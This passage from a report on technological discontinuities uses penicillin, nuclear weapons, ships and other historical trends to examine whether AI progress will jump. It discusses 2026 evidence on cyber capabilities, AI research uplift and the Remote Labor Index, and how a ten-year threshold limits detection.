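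Grace lists several possible reasons. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, and the US government spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on them. By the time scientists understood that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a much smaller bomb could not have come first.

Penicillin had no such minimum, since a tiny supply could treat one patient and a larger supply could treat more. It also had less room to improve on its predecessor, because a completed course of arsenic already seemed to cure most patients.

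But the result for nuclear weapons depends on the measure too. AI Impacts compared explosives by cost and found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional ones, though the estimates were very uncertain. A researcher with only the cost figures might have grouped the atomic bomb with penicillin, as a breakthrough that caused no clear discontinuity.

### Why products jump more often than outcomes

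The most relevant pattern for penicillin in Grace's collection is that features of products had more discontinuities than other measures. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22 trends, including syphilis deaths in the United States, averaged 0.7. Both averages include discontinuities that were not robust. Product features accounted for more than four-fifths of all the discontinuities.

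A likely reason is that one determined designer can transform a feature of a product without making the product much more useful. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of progress at the previous rate, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. Reducing syphilis deaths, by contrast, required doctors all over the country to find and treat patients, and much of the benefit took years to appear.

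Penicillin did transform at least one feature of treatment, its length. Ayres recommended about three years of mercury in 1902, the standard treatment took eighteen months in 1943, and Mahoney's penicillin course took eight days. That was about 39 years ahead of the trend from 1902 to 1943 if the trend was linear, and about 250 years ahead if it was exponential. These calculations are new and very rough. The trend rests on only two points, and counting the five-day arsenic drip would remove the jump altogether. Still, Grace's results would lead one to look for a jump in this kind of measure.

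Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the intensity of artificial light had been growing by about 0.5% a year until argon flashes put it far ahead of trend in 1943. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. If the link is real, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come.

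Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. The method may explain part of the link, because widely spaced records can make faster growth look like a jump. The decline in syphilis deaths also illustrates that the absence of a jump is not evidence that the pace has stayed the same.

### The argument from past inventions to AI

A forecaster might reason that AI trends will probably be smooth, because AI is an important invention and important inventions often leave smooth trends.

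Other cases besides penicillin support the claim that important inventions often do not cause discontinuities. Grace thought that the clearest effect of the printing press on book production was faster growth, not a jump. American cotton production was rising as rapidly before Eli Whitney's cotton gin as after it. But the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from more than a week to hours, so the claim would be too strong if it said "almost always" instead of "often".

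AI plausibly belongs in this group, but penicillin may be a poor match for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) says AI appears to be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to many other innovations and keeps improving. Penicillin only kills certain bacteria, so the printing press is probably a closer comparison.

AI Impacts' figures suggest that large jumps are rare. The trends averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, which would give a single trend about a 1% chance of one in a decade. But the estimate depends on whether the forecaster counts by year or by data point. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, so a test on which AI models set ten records a year would have about a 13% chance of one each year. Large jumps also accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress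 in a trend. After the research, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

Grace's collection included two AI trends, which she noted is not very many. Neither contained a substantial discontinuity. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made an important advance in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

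One objection is that a smooth overall trend can hide a sudden replacement. Doctors soon abandoned arsenic for penicillin, so a company that made arsenic drugs would have lost business even though the trend in syphilis deaths was smooth. Grace describes cases in which a replacement also breaks the overall trend. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic while aeroplanes improved for years, because no plane could yet fly far enough. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record liner.

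Grace says careful observers can sometimes see such a jump coming. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, so someone following both could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would abruptly cut the time needed to deliver a weapon across the ocean. This is a reason to track new AI systems while they are still worse than the people or software they might replace.

A second difference is that AI can help to build better AI, whereas a drug does not improve itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress would be unlikely to follow its old trend once computers that were themselves improving did the research. He expected the feedback either to fade quickly or to lead to explosive growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to this line of thought that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems would already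 be speeding up research by then, so progress would accelerate without a sudden break.

There is now some direct evidence of this feedback. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task and fits Christiano's gradual acceleration at least as well as a runaway. Still, this evidence makes penicillin a weaker guide to how long an AI trend will keep its present pace.

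One case also proves little by itself. Grace acknowledged that the researchers knew from the outset they would struggle to detect a jump in some measures even if there was one. Syphilis deaths had the same weakness. A forecaster can rely on the whole collection of cases instead of on penicillin, but the collection has its own selection problem and contains very little about AI.

### Capability, use and social outcomes

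Penicillin cured its first syphilis patients several years before new infections fell sharply. Anyone looking for a jump in AI likewise has to decide whether to measure what the systems can do, how much people use them, or how they affect society.

Cybersecurity offers a good recent measurement of a jump in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well a model can exploit software flaws. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of a linear trend that started in early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to thirteen months).

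The size of the advance depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on short hacking puzzles but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. A trend can also reach a dangerous level without a sudden jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model was not a break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and the renewed ability to build larger models, though he considered that ability a break in itself. He still thought that AI had crossed a threshold and that its hacking skills were now "quite scary".

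Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so the increase may partly reflect more searching, just as wider testing raised the number of reported syphilis cases. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

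Tests based on real jobs are closer to practical use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether an AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 41.3% for that model, which launched in November 2026.

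Better models account for only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents better software, generous budgets and a second AI agent to criticise their work. The index still measures capability, because the agents are redoing projects that professionals have already completed rather than working for clients.

Actual use has spread more unevenly. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. This may be partly because test scores exaggerate how useful the models are. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that many tests include only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six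 models' performance on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

Social outcomes have changed least so far. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying boom in share prices. These figures reflect spending on AI, not what people produce with it, so judging AI by them would be like judging penicillin by the money spent on factories to make it. Furman believes that AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

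Others are more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis a few months later, thought the recent improvement probably had causes that began before generative AI spread. AI's small effect so far is weak evidence about its eventual effect. The figures for early syphilis in 1945 showed no sign of the collapse that followed.

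### What a ten-year threshold can detect

Many AI measures are only a year or two old, which makes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold very hard to meet. The table shows how much progress a measure that has followed a linear trend would need to make in its next year to meet it. The figures were calculated for this report using AI Impacts' formula.

| Length of the earlier trend | Progress needed in the next year |
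|---|---|
| 30 years | More than 0.37 times all earlier progress |
| 5 years | More than 2.2 times all earlier progress |
| 1 year | More than 11 times all earlier progress |

No result on the Remote Labor Index could count as a discontinuity under this method. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, or about 3 percentage points a month. If a model completed every project successfully a month later, that would be about 20 months of progress in one month, or 19 months ahead of the trend. That lead would be too small to count, even though AI would have gone from failing most of the projects to failing none.

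The shape of the trend matters here too. If the 15.8% score dates from July 2026, Fable 5.2 was about 13 months ahead of a linear trend in November, but less than one month ahead of an exponential one. So few scores give little basis for choosing between the two trends.

Lowering the threshold to, say, six months would catch more of the events that matter in a fast-moving field, but also more noise. Mythos Preview would meet that threshold on Epoch AI's central estimate but not at the lower end of its range. Reporting the lead in months with its uncertainty, as Epoch AI did, is more informative than just saying whether a discontinuity occurred.
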